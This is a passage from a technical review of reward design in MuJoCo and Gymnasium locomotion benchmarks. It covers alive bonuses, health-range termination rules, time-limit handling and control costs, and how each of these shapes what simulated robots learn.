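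Two later papers on similar methods reported the same problem. In one of them, *ClipUp* (2020), Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava trained policies by sampling pairs of variations on the current policy and estimating the direction of improvement, or gradient, from their scores. Their update rule, also called ClipUp, fixes the length of the estimated gradient, adds momentum from earlier steps and caps the size of the resulting step. They cited Mania and colleagues' warning about standing still, reported the same behaviour in their own experiments, and removed the alive bonus from Walker2d and Humanoid.

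Toklu and colleagues then trained linear policies 30 times on each task, and their method scored above 6,000 on Humanoid. They also removed the alive bonus from a harder humanoid task in PyBullet, another physics simulator, and cut its training episodes from 1,000 steps to 200, reasoning that starting to walk is the hardest part. The median run reached 3,500, the threshold for solving the task, after about 15 hours.

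Their description of early training supports the account of why standing comes first. Under most of the initial policies the robot falls immediately, so a small sample gives little information about which direction is better. Their algorithm therefore enlarges the sample until the episodes add up to a set number of steps, and shrinks it once the robots stay up. This handles early falls without rewarding the robot for standing.

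*Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) describes Humanoid policies that stood still until the time limit. The team subtracted the alive bonus of 5 points per step during training. All three groups used direct policy search, so their experience is good evidence about such methods but much weaker evidence about algorithms that learn from individual steps.

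### Too little bonus and too much

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested such an algorithm, TD3, which learns a value estimate from individual steps and uses it to improve the policy. They trained PyBullet's Walker2D with an alive bonus of 0, 1 or 5 and averaged the results over ten random seeds. To compare the policies fairly, they left the bonus out of the test scores.

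With the same algorithm and robot, the default bonus of 1 clearly did best. With no bonus, the walker had too much trouble finding a basic gait and fell forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never stepped forward.

In Gymnasium's Hopper, an alive bonus of 0 favours diving, because the hopper gets 31 points for tipping forward and nothing for standing still. A bonus of 1 raises the total reward for standing to 1,000.

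The three values don't transfer directly to the MuJoCo tasks because PyBullet's walker has a different reward formula. It penalizes collisions and approaching the joint limits, and its alive term can turn negative after a fall. Humanoid's default bonus is 5, so that value isn't too large for every robot. Reda and colleagues also caution that algorithms other than TD3 may respond differently. Their experiment is still the most direct test of the bonus, because only the bonus's size changed between runs.

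Reda and colleagues found that the choice of actions also matters. In most of these tasks, the policy sets the torque at each joint. In a variant, it set target angles and a simple controller computed the torques. This made standing easier to learn, because the policy only had to output one constant set of angles, so training got stuck on standing still more often. The problem was worst in Walker2D. They got around it by using more varied starting poses for the first 180,000 training steps, which forced the robot to do more than hold still.

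In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) penalized falling. They trained pairs of simulated ants and humanoids to compete at games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Winning earned 1,000 points, but untrained robots almost never win, so the researchers began with a reward at every step for basic skills such as standing and moving. This reward included an alive term adapted from Gym, but a fallen robot lost points instead of getting 0. The humanoid got +5 for each step it stayed up and −5 for each step after it fell, while the ant got +1 or −1.

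If the fall ends the episode, the change from 0 to −5 takes 5 points from the humanoid, as much as missing one bonus. This is small compared with the future bonuses it already loses by falling, which are worth 500 points at γ = 0.99. If the episode continues, a fallen humanoid loses 5 points on every step until it gets up, which is a much stronger incentive. But its total reward may then be negative, which would make ending the episode attractive again.

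The penalty didn't keep the robots from learning mainly to stand. Bansal and colleagues normally phased out the per-step reward over the first 10–15% of training. When they kept it throughout, the sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the goalkeeper learned to stay upright but not to defend. Robots trained with the phase-out beat those trained without it by a clear margin over 800 games. The per-step reward helped at the start and became a distraction only once the robots had learned to stand.

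Diving still appears in recent work. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a humanoid trained only to reach a target lunged at it at full speed and collapsed on arrival. When the objective also required it to stay at the target, it slowed down on the way and kept its balance.

### The case for keeping the bonus

The best argument for the bonus is that without it, termination can do more harm than good. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that has to balance upright. It plotted the total score for many policies, so that local optima appeared as separate peaks, and compared the plots with and without a rule that ended the episode when the pole tilted too far.

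With non-negative rewards, the termination rule removed a false optimum in which the pole hung straight down and the policy still collected some reward. With negative rewards, the same rule created a new false optimum, in which the policy tipped the pole over as soon as possible to avoid accumulating more negative reward. Adding an alive bonus, or a penalty on termination, largely fixed this problem. Plots for a simulated humanoid also showed fewer local optima with termination than without it.

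So the bonus replaces one local optimum with another. That can be an improvement, since a robot that can stand is closer to walking than one that dives. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* instead favours converting costs into rewards between 0 and 1, so that no separate bonus needs tuning, but this conversion slowed optimisation in the pendulum experiments.

Mania and colleagues offer a second defence of the bonus, but only as a guess about the designers' reasons. Many algorithms train stochastic policies, which add random noise to every action. Such a policy can't hold still, so it keeps trying small movements even after it has learned to balance. The bonus teaches it to stay upright while it does so. ARS runs each policy without this noise, so a robot can stand still without trying any of these movements.

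Results from gradient-based methods fit this defence. TRPO scored 6,000 points on Humanoid, more than a policy can earn by standing still. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained Gymnasium's Hopper with PPO, another gradient-based algorithm that uses noisy actions. Their method combined forward speed and the alive bonus into one main reward and, during training, adjusted the weight of that reward relative to penalties for torque and tilt. The robot hopped 6.6 metres, 20% further than with the default reward.

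Those 6.6 metres are worth 825 points of forward reward, less than the 1,000 available for standing still, and training with the default reward produced only about 5.5 metres. PPO therefore learned to hop under the default reward even though hopping added fewer points than a full episode of alive bonuses. The distance is also well below what is possible, so a policy that learns to move doesn't necessarily learn a fast gait.

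*Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (Wang, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) simulated a sprinter with 136 muscle-tendon units. The reward was almost the same as in the Gym tasks: forward speed, minus a penalty for straining the joints, plus a fixed reward for not triggering a termination rule. The episode ended if the sprinter fell or left the lane. Trained with a fast variant of TD3, the sprinter ran 100 metres in about 10 seconds, with a gait close to that of real athletes.

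Wang and colleagues didn't test the sprinter without its alive term, so their result doesn't establish that the bonus helped. It does show that a constant bonus need not keep a gradient-based method from learning to run, even with a body much harder to control than Humanoid's. Their simulator also produced experience at 1,000 times real speed, which gave the method more chances to find a working stride.

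Researchers still use the bonus. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system that trains humanoid robots from human motion, applies the sign argument by including a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. *WestWorld* (2026), which predicts how robots will move, calculates its hopper's reward with the standard Gymnasium formula, including the alive bonus of 1.

On this evidence, the bonus helps algorithms that learn from noisy individual steps, provided it isn't too large compared with the forward reward the robot can realistically earn. Subtracting the bonus during training is better supported for methods that compare whole episodes of a noiseless policy.

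### What a score with the bonus in it means

The bonus also makes results harder to interpret. Researchers often measure learning speed by counting the episodes an algorithm needs to reach a reward threshold. Mania and colleagues found that earlier papers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for Humanoid, and they argued that neither was meaningful for locomotion. A humanoid passes 2,500 by standing still for slightly more than half an episode. If it stays upright for the whole episode, it needs only another 280 points to reach 5,280, which it can earn by travelling about 3.4 metres in 15 seconds.

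They chose a score of 6,000 instead, which standing still can't reach. This is still a modest test of walking, because a humanoid that stays up for the whole episode only needs to cover 12 metres, at 0.8 m/s. If a paper leaves the bonus out of its scores, the humanoid has to cover 72 metres, at 4.8 m/s, to reach 6,000. A paper that changes the reward for training therefore has to specify which reward its published scores use.

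Even with the standard reward, a return can be ambiguous. A hopper that scores 1,000 may have stood still for the full 1,000 steps, or it may have hopped at 2 m/s and fallen after about 333. Reporting the average episode length next to the return would separate the two, since subtracting the bonuses leaves roughly the forward reward, and dividing that by 125 gives the distance in metres. (Versions before 5 also paid the bonus on the falling step, which shifts the result by at most one bonus per episode.)

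## Healthy ranges: when an episode ends and which gaits that excludes

In Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, the episode ends if the torso's height, or in some tasks one of a few other quantities, is outside the healthy range after an environment step. These ranges are meant to detect falls, but they vary a lot between robots and don't always match what an onlooker would call falling. For example, an ant lying on its back counts as healthy.

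### What the bounds rule out

This table gives the version 5 height bounds as distances from the torso's starting height, in metres, and the angle bounds in degrees.

| Robot | Starting height | Permitted drop | Permitted rise | Largest torso tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.25 | 0.55 | no limit | 11.5° |
| Walker2d | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 57.3° |
| Ant | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.25 | no limit |
| Humanoid | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | no limit |

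Hopper has by far the strictest limit on tilt. Its torso must stay above 0.7 m and within 0.2 radians of vertical, which rules out sliding, crawling, somersaults and even a sprinter's forward lean. A torso that tips at 2 radians per second goes from upright to the limit in a tenth of a second, or about 12 environment steps. These limits hardly restrict the leg, so the hopper can shuffle, hop in a deep crouch or leap as high as its motors allow.

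Hopper's remaining state values, which are its joint angles and all its velocities, must lie between −100 and 100. No plausible gait comes near these limits, since a joint would have to spin at 16 revolutions per second or the robot would have to travel at 360 km/h to exceed them. The policy receives velocities clipped to between −10 and 10, but the check uses the unclipped values, according to the Farama Foundation.

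Walker2d's torso can lean much further, up to 1 radian, but it can't become horizontal. That excludes crawling on the belly, which a walker learned in an experiment that didn't require it to stand. It also excludes somersaults. The walker can still run bent forward at 45 degrees, or hop on one leg and drag the other.

For Ant, the Farama Foundation lists only two conditions for staying healthy, which are that the state values are finite and that the torso's centre is between 0.2 and 1.0 m above the ground. The policy observes the torso's orientation, but the check doesn't use it. In the robot's model file, the torso is a sphere with a radius of 0.25 m, so when the ant lies on its back with its torso on the ground, the centre is still 5 cm above the lower limit. The ant stays healthy and keeps collecting 1 point per step. It is almost impossible for the centre to fall below 0.2 m in any position.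 MuJoCo lets colliding surfaces overlap slightly, so a very hard landing might bring it that low, but toppling over won't.

An Ant score can include reward earned after a fall. If an ant runs at 4 m/s for 200 steps and then flips onto its back for good, it earns 1,000 points before the flip and another 800 while lying there, ignoring costs. A full-length episode is good evidence that the robot stayed up in Hopper, but not in Ant. In Safety-Gymnasium, a related library of tasks, the ant's episode does end when it falls headfirst.

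Humanoid's rule also checks only height, but it excludes more because the lower limit is much closer to the starting height. The torso has to stay between 1.0 and 2.0 m, so the humanoid can't lie down or crawl. (The 2016 version by Duan and colleagues let the torso sink to 0.8 m.) Within those limits, the humanoid can face any direction, bend over, spin or even cartwheel. The rule also allows the one-legged hopping, backward walking and swirling gaits that Mania and colleagues saw.

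### Why there are upper limits

Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also have an upper height limit, which is unrelated to falling. The Farama Foundation's pages give no reason for the limit.

The upper height limits restrict jumping. Ant's limit is 0.25 m above its starting height, and to reach it in free flight, Ant has to leave the starting height with an upward speed of 2.2 m/s. Humanoid needs 3.4 m/s to reach its own limit, and Walker2d needs 3.8 m/s. A gait of high bounds would end the episode in mid-air, even if the robot were about to land safely.

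The limits also catch simulation errors, such as a bad contact that flings the robot upwards. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), which trains similar robots from camera images, ends episodes when the robot has clearly fallen, left the camera frame or reached a physically impossible state. Its upper height limit for the hopper is 15, far higher than the robot could hop, so only a simulation fault would trigger it. Ant's limit of 1.0 m is low enough to restrict the gait as well.

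### Hopper's rule printed backwards

An older page of the Farama Foundation's Gym documentation reverses Hopper's termination rule. It lists the episode as ending when the height becomes *greater* than 0.7 m ("hopper has hopped too high") or when the torso angle becomes *less* than 0.2 radians ("hopper has fallen down"). The same page gives a starting height of 1.25 m and a starting angle of about zero, so under this rule every episode would end on its first step. The code never worked that way, and another page of the Gym documentation correctly describes the ranges as bounds within which the hopper is healthy.

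The angle error comes from the rllab paper. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017), which used rllab's tasks, repeated it.

The Farama Foundation's current Walker2D page still contains a smaller error. The text puts the torso angle at index 2 of the default observation, but the table on the same page lists the torso angle at index 1 and the thigh angle at index 2.

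Such errors in the documentation do no harm as long as people run the official code, but some researchers have to reproduce the termination rule outside it. Model-based methods learn to predict the effects of the robot's actions, then plan or train with those predictions. They also have to determine when an imagined episode would end, or they will count rewards that a fallen robot could never collect. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had to add a learned termination signal to two such methods before running them on the Gym tasks that end on a fall. A signal learned from data doesn't depend on the documentation, but someone who coded Walker2d's check from the text would wrongly test the thigh.

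*PROF* (2025) includes Hopper's description, with its health rule, in prompts for a language model that writes reward code. The prompts use the correct wording, whereas the older page would have described an upright hopper as unhealthy.

### Robots that can't get up

Because an episode ends as soon as the robot leaves the healthy range, the training data contain almost no states outside it. Episodes also start from nearly the same pose. In Hopper, the starting positions and velocities vary randomly by at most 0.005. The policy therefore trains on a narrow range of states around its usual gait.

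In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) found that a policy can score very well without learning to do much else. They trained simple policies on version 1 of the tasks, some linear in the robot's observations and others linear in random sine functions of those observations. With action noise switched off, the sine-based policies scored 5,867 on the walker and 3,810 on the hopper, compared with published scores of 5,594 and 3,668 for neural networks trained with TRPO. Yet small disturbances made the walker fall, and it couldn't get up. They call such policies "trajectory centric" and attribute this behavior to both the narrow range of starting poses and the termination rules.

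They then redesigned the tasks by removing all termination, starting some of the walker's episodes with the robot lying on the ground, and replacing the alive bonus with a penalty of 3 times the squared difference between the torso's height and a desired height. A robot whose torso was one metre too low lost 3 points per step, as many as it earned by moving at 3 m/s. The hopper learned to get up and then hop forward, and the walker learned to get up and walk. Even a linear policy could do this with the walker, though its gait was less efficient.

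They changed the starts, the reward, the termination rule and some of the robots' masses and motor strengths together, so the new behaviour can't be traced to any one change. In a separate test that came closer to isolating the effects, they pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second and measured how far each then travelled, comparing policies trained with termination, without termination but from the usual starts, and from diverse starts. Diverse starts were important for the best results. The swimmer has never had a rule that ends the episode after a fall, but when trained from its usual start it couldn't turn back after its heading changed, which also suggests that starts matter. Switching off termination is therefore unlikely to produce a robust robot unless the starting poses change as well.

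Reda and colleagues measured the effect of the starting pose in PyBullet. They trained TD3 policies from an almost fixed pose, then tested them with each joint's starting angle drawn from a larger share of its range. For comparison, they also trained policies with these more varied starting angles.

| Robot | Share of joint range in test | Narrow training, narrow test | Narrow training, wide test | Wide training, wide test |
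|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 30% | 2,459 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D | 100% | 2,459 | 10 | 585 |
| Hopper | 40% | 2,300 | 397 | 995 |
| Ant | 100% | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |

The clearest result is in the first row, where a walker trained on the wider starts scored nearly as much as one that always started upright, so those starts were manageable. The walker trained from the fixed pose lost about three quarters of its score on them. At 100% of the joint range, training on wider starts helped much less, probably because the walker cannot recover from many of those poses.

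HalfCheetah and Ant lost far less. Reda and colleagues attribute this to the two bodies' stability after a fall, since they settle into similar resting poses from many different starts. The scoring exaggerates the difference, because a bad start soon ends a walker's episode, while HalfCheetah has the full 1,000 steps to recover.

### Mistaking the time limit for a fall

The difference between a fall and the time limit matters when an algorithm updates its value estimate v̂. Most algorithms for these tasks move the estimate towards a target y after each step:

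y = r, if the robot has fallen

y = r + γ · v̂(s′), in all other cases, including the time limit

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state that the step led to. A common mistake is to use the first line for both kinds of ending.

The error grows with the discount factor. If a hopper earns 3 points on every step and never falls, the true value of its state with γ = 0.99 is 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. If the algorithm treats step 1,000 as a fall, the target for that step is only 3. The observations don't include the step count, so step 1,000 looks like any other, and the estimate settles at an average. With one wrong target in every 1,000, that average satisfies v = 3 + 0.99 × 0.999 × v, which gives 273, or 9% too low. With γ = 0.999, the estimate is about 1,500 instead of 3,000.

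*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right way to handle a time limit depends on the goal. If the robot only has to do well within a fixed time, the limit is part of the task, and the policy should observe the time remaining. If the robot should keep going indefinitely, the limit is only there for convenience in training, and the algorithm should use the second line of the formula when time runs out.

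They tested the first treatment by giving PPO the remaining time as an extra input, which improved its performance and stability across the MuJoCo tasks. With γ = 0.99, ordinary PPO often kept pace at first and then levelled off, for instance in Walker2d and Humanoid. This happened because a better policy falls less often, so it reaches the time limit more often and gets more of the wrong targets. With γ = 1, ordinary PPO often collapsed.

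In Hopper episodes of 300 steps, an agent given the time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The dive gained distance, and the episode ended before the hopper could fall. Ordinary PPO with γ = 1 instead learned to stay in place and collect the alive bonus. So methods that don't compare whole episodes can also learn to stand still, although the faulty targets may have contributed to it here.

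For the second treatment, they trained Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. Using the value estimate at the time limit clearly beat ordinary PPO, including a version trained on the usual 1,000-step episodes. Even when trained in 200-step episodes (1.6 simulated seconds), the hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or more than two simulated hours.

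Treating a time-out as a real ending can do more damage in algorithms that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, such as TD3 and SAC. How often a policy reaches the time limit changes as it improves, so the stored endings go out of date. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a program had to find its way to a goal. When the program treated time-outs as real endings, its performance fell quickly as the store of experience grew. With corrected targets, the size of the store hardly mattered.

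Reda and colleagues repeated the comparison with TD3 on PyBullet's locomotion tasks, using ten random seeds and changing only the target at the time limit. Scores improved significantly, most in Ant and HalfCheetah, where robots reach the limit more readily. This agrees with the explanation for the PPO results. It also matters when comparing papers, because two implementations of the same algorithm can differ in this one line of code, and Reda and colleagues note that researchers often don't document the choice.

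When Gym still used one "done" flag for both falls and time limits, one programmer on GitHub had to ignore it in HalfCheetah, where it never signals a fall. Ignoring the flag is correct there, but in Hopper it would make the algorithm treat a fall as if the episode continued. The algorithm would then count estimated future reward that the robot can't earn, so falling would appear to lose almost no reward.

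If the robot falls exactly at the 1,000-step limit, Gymnasium sets both `terminated` and `truncated` to true, and termination takes precedence. Towers and colleagues explain the difference between the two with a car race. If the race ends at the finish line, a driver can cross it in a way that would lead to a crash a moment later, but if only the recording stops there, the driver has to stay in control.

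In the locomotion tasks, a correctly written algorithm therefore learns to keep going, although its published score covers only the first 1,000 steps. The difference in points is small, since a hopper can gain only 31 points by tipping forward at the end, about 1% of a return of 3,000.

### Switching the rule off

Users can disable the fall rule by setting `terminate_when_unhealthy` to False. Every episode then lasts 1,000 steps, and in version 5 a fallen robot gets no alive bonus until it returns to the healthy range.

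This greatly reduces the reward lost by falling. With γ = 0.99, a hopper that earns 3 points per step normally loses 300 in discounted future reward when it falls. If it can instead get up in 50 steps, earning nothing meanwhile, it loses about 120.

The change also permits gaits that the rule had excluded, and whether they score well depends on the size of the bonus. A hopper that slides along the ground at 2 m/s scores 2,000 points over an episode, twice as much as one that stands still, though hopping at the same speed scores 3,000. A humanoid that crawls at 1 m/s scores only 1,250, against 5,000 for standing. Without the rule, Hopper therefore becomes more like HalfCheetah, while Humanoid still rewards staying upright much more than crawling.

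Training is likely to be slower without the termination rule. Early in training, a hopper might fall after 20 steps. If the episode ends there, 1,000 steps of simulation give it 50 attempts at hopping. Otherwise, it gets one attempt and spends the other 980 steps on the floor, where it may learn to get up but learns nothing about hopping.

*Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) describes training a hopper, an ant and three other robots in dflex, a simulator that lets an algorithm compute how each action affects later motion. The paper reports that it was "crucial" to end episodes early when the robot sank too low or tilted too far. However, its own algorithm, AHAC, solved every task without those conditions, only more slowly.

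That result may not carry over to Gymnasium, because the reward used there penalises a low body steeply. The penalty is 2 points per step at 10 centimetres below the threshold and 8 at 20 centimetres. That reward therefore strongly favours getting up after a fall, whereas a fallen Hopper in Gymnasium only misses a bonus of 1. An earlier paper that used dflex, *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022), likewise ended its hopper's episodes only for low height and handled tilt with a reward term.

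The most direct test on Gym's own Hopper is in *Can we hop in general* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024), which compares three algorithms with and without forced termination, using 30 random seeds. SAC, which learns without a model of the physics, earned similar returns either way, and so did ALM, which learns a model. MBPO, another model-based method, struggled without termination. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that MBPO's model then also has to predict how a fallen robot thrashes on the ground, which is harder than predicting a regular hop.

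Voelcker and colleagues wanted to know why algorithms that do well on Gym's Hopper do badly on the DeepMind Control Suite's version, which has no fall rule. The SAC and ALM results suggest that termination isn't the main reason. Termination may matter more for DIAYN, an algorithm that learns without reward by looking for behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. DIAYN had produced a variety of moving skills on Gym's Hopper, but on the Control Suite's hopper it produced static poses, with the robot going straight to a position and staying there.

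Voelcker and colleagues attribute the difference to termination. Different poses on the ground are easy to tell apart, and without a fall rule the robot can hold them for the whole episode. The explanation is plausible, but the Control Suite's hopper also has an extra joint, and they didn't report a DIAYN run on Gym's Hopper with the rule switched off.

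## Control costs: their size and their effect on behaviour

The control cost, w_c · ‖a‖², squares each motor's action, so doubling an action quadruples its contribution. Squaring also makes the total lower when effort is spread across motors or time steps. One motor at full strength adds w_c, while two motors at half strength add 0.25w_c each, or half as much in total. Likewise, two steps at half strength add half as much as one step at full strength followed by a step at rest.

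The control cost depends on the size of each action, not on how much the action changes between steps. Switching a motor between +1 and −1 on every step therefore incurs the same penalty as holding it at +1.

### Random and full-strength actions

An untrained policy behaves more or less randomly. If each motor's action is equally likely to be anywhere between −L and L, its square averages L²/3, and the expected cost per step for a robot with n motors is

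w_c · n · L²/3

In Ant, uniformly random actions give an average control cost of 0.5 × 8 × 1/3 = 1.33 per step. Running every motor at its limit gives a cost of w_c · n · L², three times as much. The last column of this table gives the extra forward speed that would cancel this larger cost.

| Task | Random actions, per step | Full strength, per step | Full strength, 1,000 steps | Equivalent speed (m/s) |
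|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.003 |
| Walker2d | 0.002 | 0.006 | 6 | 0.006 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | 0.6 | 600 | 0.6 |
| Ant | 1.33 | 4 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.27 | 272 | 0.22 |
| Swimmer | 0.00007 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

Full-strength control uses up 0.3% of the alive bonus in Hopper and about 5% in Humanoid. In Ant it costs four times the bonus.

### The untrained ant

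An ant taking random actions gains 1 point per step for being healthy and loses an average of 1.33 to the control cost. It makes no steady progress in any direction, so on average it loses about a third of a point for every step it stays alive, or 333 points over a full episode. Only about 22% of random actions have a control cost smaller than the healthy reward.

Ending the episode would stop the losses, as explained in the section on the alive bonus. But the ant can hardly fall low enough to leave its healthy range, so its only practical way to end the episode is to leap until its torso is more than a metre above the ground.

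Using less force is a much easier way to improve the return. If the random actions stay between −0.87 and 0.87, the cost equals the bonus. If the ant switches its motors off, it collects nearly 1,000 points, even if it is lying on its back. The ant can thus improve its return by more than 1,300 points without learning anything about walking.

An ant that does nothing scores 1,000 points over an episode. To score more, it must move faster (in m/s) than its control cost per step. Driving all eight motors at half strength deducts 1 point per step, so the ant must average more than 1 m/s, or cover more than 50 metres over the episode. If it moves at 0.5 m/s with the same effort, it scores only 500. The alive bonus and the control cost therefore both favour standing still in Ant, whereas the control cost hardly matters in Hopper and Walker2d.

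### Full strength in Hopper and Walker2d

A hopper that runs all its motors at full torque for a whole episode loses 3 points, which it can offset by travelling another 2.4 centimetres. A walker loses 6 points, which it can offset by travelling another 4.8 centimetres.

A short calculation gives the point at which the cost starts to restrain a motor. Suppose that each unit of action on one motor adds b points to the robot's future reward. The best action maximises b·a − w_c·a², so it is

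a = b / (2w_c), or the motor's limit if that is smaller

With a limit of 1, the motor should hold back only if b is below 2w_c. That threshold is 1 point in Ant, 0.2 in HalfCheetah and 0.002 in Hopper and Walker2d. In the last two tasks, a motor should go to its limit whenever doing so gains the robot more than about a sixtieth of a millimetre. (The calculation treats the benefit as proportional to the action, which is a reasonable approximation over 8 milliseconds.)

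Trained hoppers use a lot of force. In the PPO experiment by Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, the method that adjusted its penalties during training produced an average torque of 0.33, on a scale where the motor's maximum is 1. This was 57% less than with the default reward, which implies an average of about 0.77 for the default hopper. The hopper that used less torque also travelled further, so the extra force did not increase distance. Yet under the default formula, the effort it saved would have added at most 2 points to its reward per 1,000 steps.

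The penalties covered both torque and tilt, but a version with only the torque penalty reduced torque just as much. The reduction therefore came from penalising torque rather than from keeping the torso upright.

### Bang-bang control

Bang-bang control switches a motor only between its two extremes. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) investigated why trained policies so often behave this way, and how much performance they would lose if restricted to it.

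Part of their answer comes from optimal control theory. They consider a system whose motion changes in proportion to the action, and apply Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that the best action has to satisfy at every moment. The result depends on how the reward charges for actions:

- If actions are free, the best action is always −1 or +1, except in special cases where the condition doesn't settle the matter.
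- If the cost is proportional to |a|, the best action is −1, 0 or +1, so the motor is either off or at full strength.
- If the cost is proportional to a², intermediate actions are generally best.

The Gym tasks formally belong in the third group, but the control cost weight in Hopper and Walker2d is so small that their best policies should look much like those without a control cost.

Seyde and colleagues used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a separate benchmark with its own walker, cheetah and humanoid. Six of the eight have no action cost. In four learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2), they replaced the usual Gaussian policy, which can pick any value in the motor's range, with one that randomly picks either the minimum or the maximum for each motor, using weighted odds. They trained every combination with four random seeds.

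The bang-bang policies, which choose at random between full-strength actions in either direction, generally scored about as well as the Gaussian ones. The few exceptions included SAC on the pole-balancing tasks and DreamerV2 on a task of spinning an object with a finger. In the pole-balancing task with an action cost, the bang-bang policy swung the pole up and balanced it but kept incurring the cost of full-strength pushes when tiny ones would have been enough.

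Seyde and colleagues also recorded the actions of trained Gaussian policies over 1,000 steps. These policies could output moderate actions, but mostly output extreme ones, especially on the walker and a four-legged robot. To check whether bang-bang control scored well only because it explores more during training, the researchers trained bang-bang students to imitate finished Gaussian policies. The students did well on everything except the humanoid.

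In simulation, bang-bang policies performed about as well as Gaussian policies with delayed, noisy or missing sensor readings, possibly because a heavy body smooths out sudden changes in force. On a physical robot, bang-bang control would wear out the hardware, and none of these rewards includes a term for wear.

These results did not come from the Gym tasks, whose rewards differ in other ways too. They probably apply best to Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, where the control penalty is very small. They are a poor guide to Ant, where full-strength control has to add 4 m/s of forward speed to offset its penalty.

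### Actions beyond the motor's limits

A Gaussian policy samples its actions from a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so an action sometimes calls for more force than a motor can deliver. The control cost could then be calculated from either the sampled action or the weaker one that the motor carried out.

Gym's code for Hopper calculates the control cost by summing the squares of the action's entries and multiplying the sum by the weight. It doesn't clip the entries first, so the cost depends on the requested action, even if the simulator then clips it. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, a reimplementation in another library, uses the same formula. The clipping happens inside the simulator. A comment in Debian's *MjActuator.cs*, a file from MuJoCo's source code, describes a setting that automatically clamps an actuator's input to its permitted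 range while the simulation runs.

If a policy outputs 2 for every motor in Ant, the ant moves exactly as it would with an output of 1, but the control cost is 16 points per step instead of 4. So the full-strength costs in the table are maximums only for policies that stay within the action limits.

Some training programs clip the action before they pass it to the environment, and the robot then pays only for what its motors do. The difference can be large early in training. Suppose a policy's actions average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1:

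| Task | Cost per step, unclipped | Cost per step, clipped first |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Ant | 4 | 2.06 |
| Humanoid | 1.7 | 0.22 |

Humanoid's cost changes the most because its limits are only ±0.4, and 69% of these actions fall outside them.

Basing the control cost on the requested action discourages requests beyond the motor limits. In Ant, requesting 2 instead of 1 from every motor produces no extra torque but lowers the reward by 12 points per step. If the program clips the action before computing the cost, both requests earn the same reward, so training no longer discourages the larger one. The effect is weak in Hopper even without this clipping, since requesting ten times the limit from all three motors incurs a control cost of only 0.3 points per step.

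Two policies can therefore move a robot identically but get different scores because one program clips actions to the permitted range and the other doesn't. This doesn't affect policies that already keep their output within that range with a function such as tanh, as SAC policies usually do.

### Too heavy or too light

The control cost also penalises exploration. If a policy outputs a mean action μ and adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the expected square of the action is μ² + σ². With σ = 0.5 on all eight of an ant's motors, the noise alone reduces the reward by 1 point per step (ignoring clipping), whatever the mean action is. Making the actions less random can reduce this penalty, but the ant then tries fewer new movements.

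Seyde and colleagues showed that penalising actions can prevent learning when rewards are rare. They modified a walking task so that the robot received no reward until its ordinary reward passed 0.5 out of 1, and they made similar versions of a pole-balancing task and the four-legged run. They then subtracted half of the mean squared action at each step. Gaussian policies and policies that could choose between −1, 0 and +1 stopped exploring and learned to do nothing, which gave them a return of 0. Bang-bang policies, which could choose only −1 or +1, solved the tasks because their penalty was 0.5 per step whichever actions they chose.

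The Gym tasks are easier in one respect, because they reward any forward movement. But the control cost in Ant can reach 4 points per step, eight times as much as in that experiment, and the robot also receives a reward for lying still.

A light cost has the opposite problem, because it leaves the robot free to flail, as Henderson and colleagues' swimmer did.

Raising the weight doesn't reliably improve the gait, though. Seyde and colleagues added two penalties to their walker and their four-legged robot, one on the squared action and one on the change from the previous action. The second penalty requires adding the previous action to the policy's observations, since the reward can't be predicted without it. The penalties made the actions smaller and smoother, as intended, but the gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances, and the four-legged robot scored lower on the original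 reward.

This seems to conflict with the result for the hopper, which used less torque and went further. The way the penalty was applied may explain the difference. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong varied its weight throughout training and relaxed it whenever the robot was well within its limits, while Seyde and colleagues kept theirs fixed. The robots and algorithms also differed, so the two experiments can't show whether the weighting was the cause.

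### Setting the weight

The version 5 developers recommend starting with a control-cost weight of 0 while prototyping and raising it as needed. This order makes sense given the ant's reward figures, because a robot trained with a large weight from the start may learn to stay still if moving lowers its total reward. If a robot doesn't move at a weight of 0, the control cost can't be the reason.

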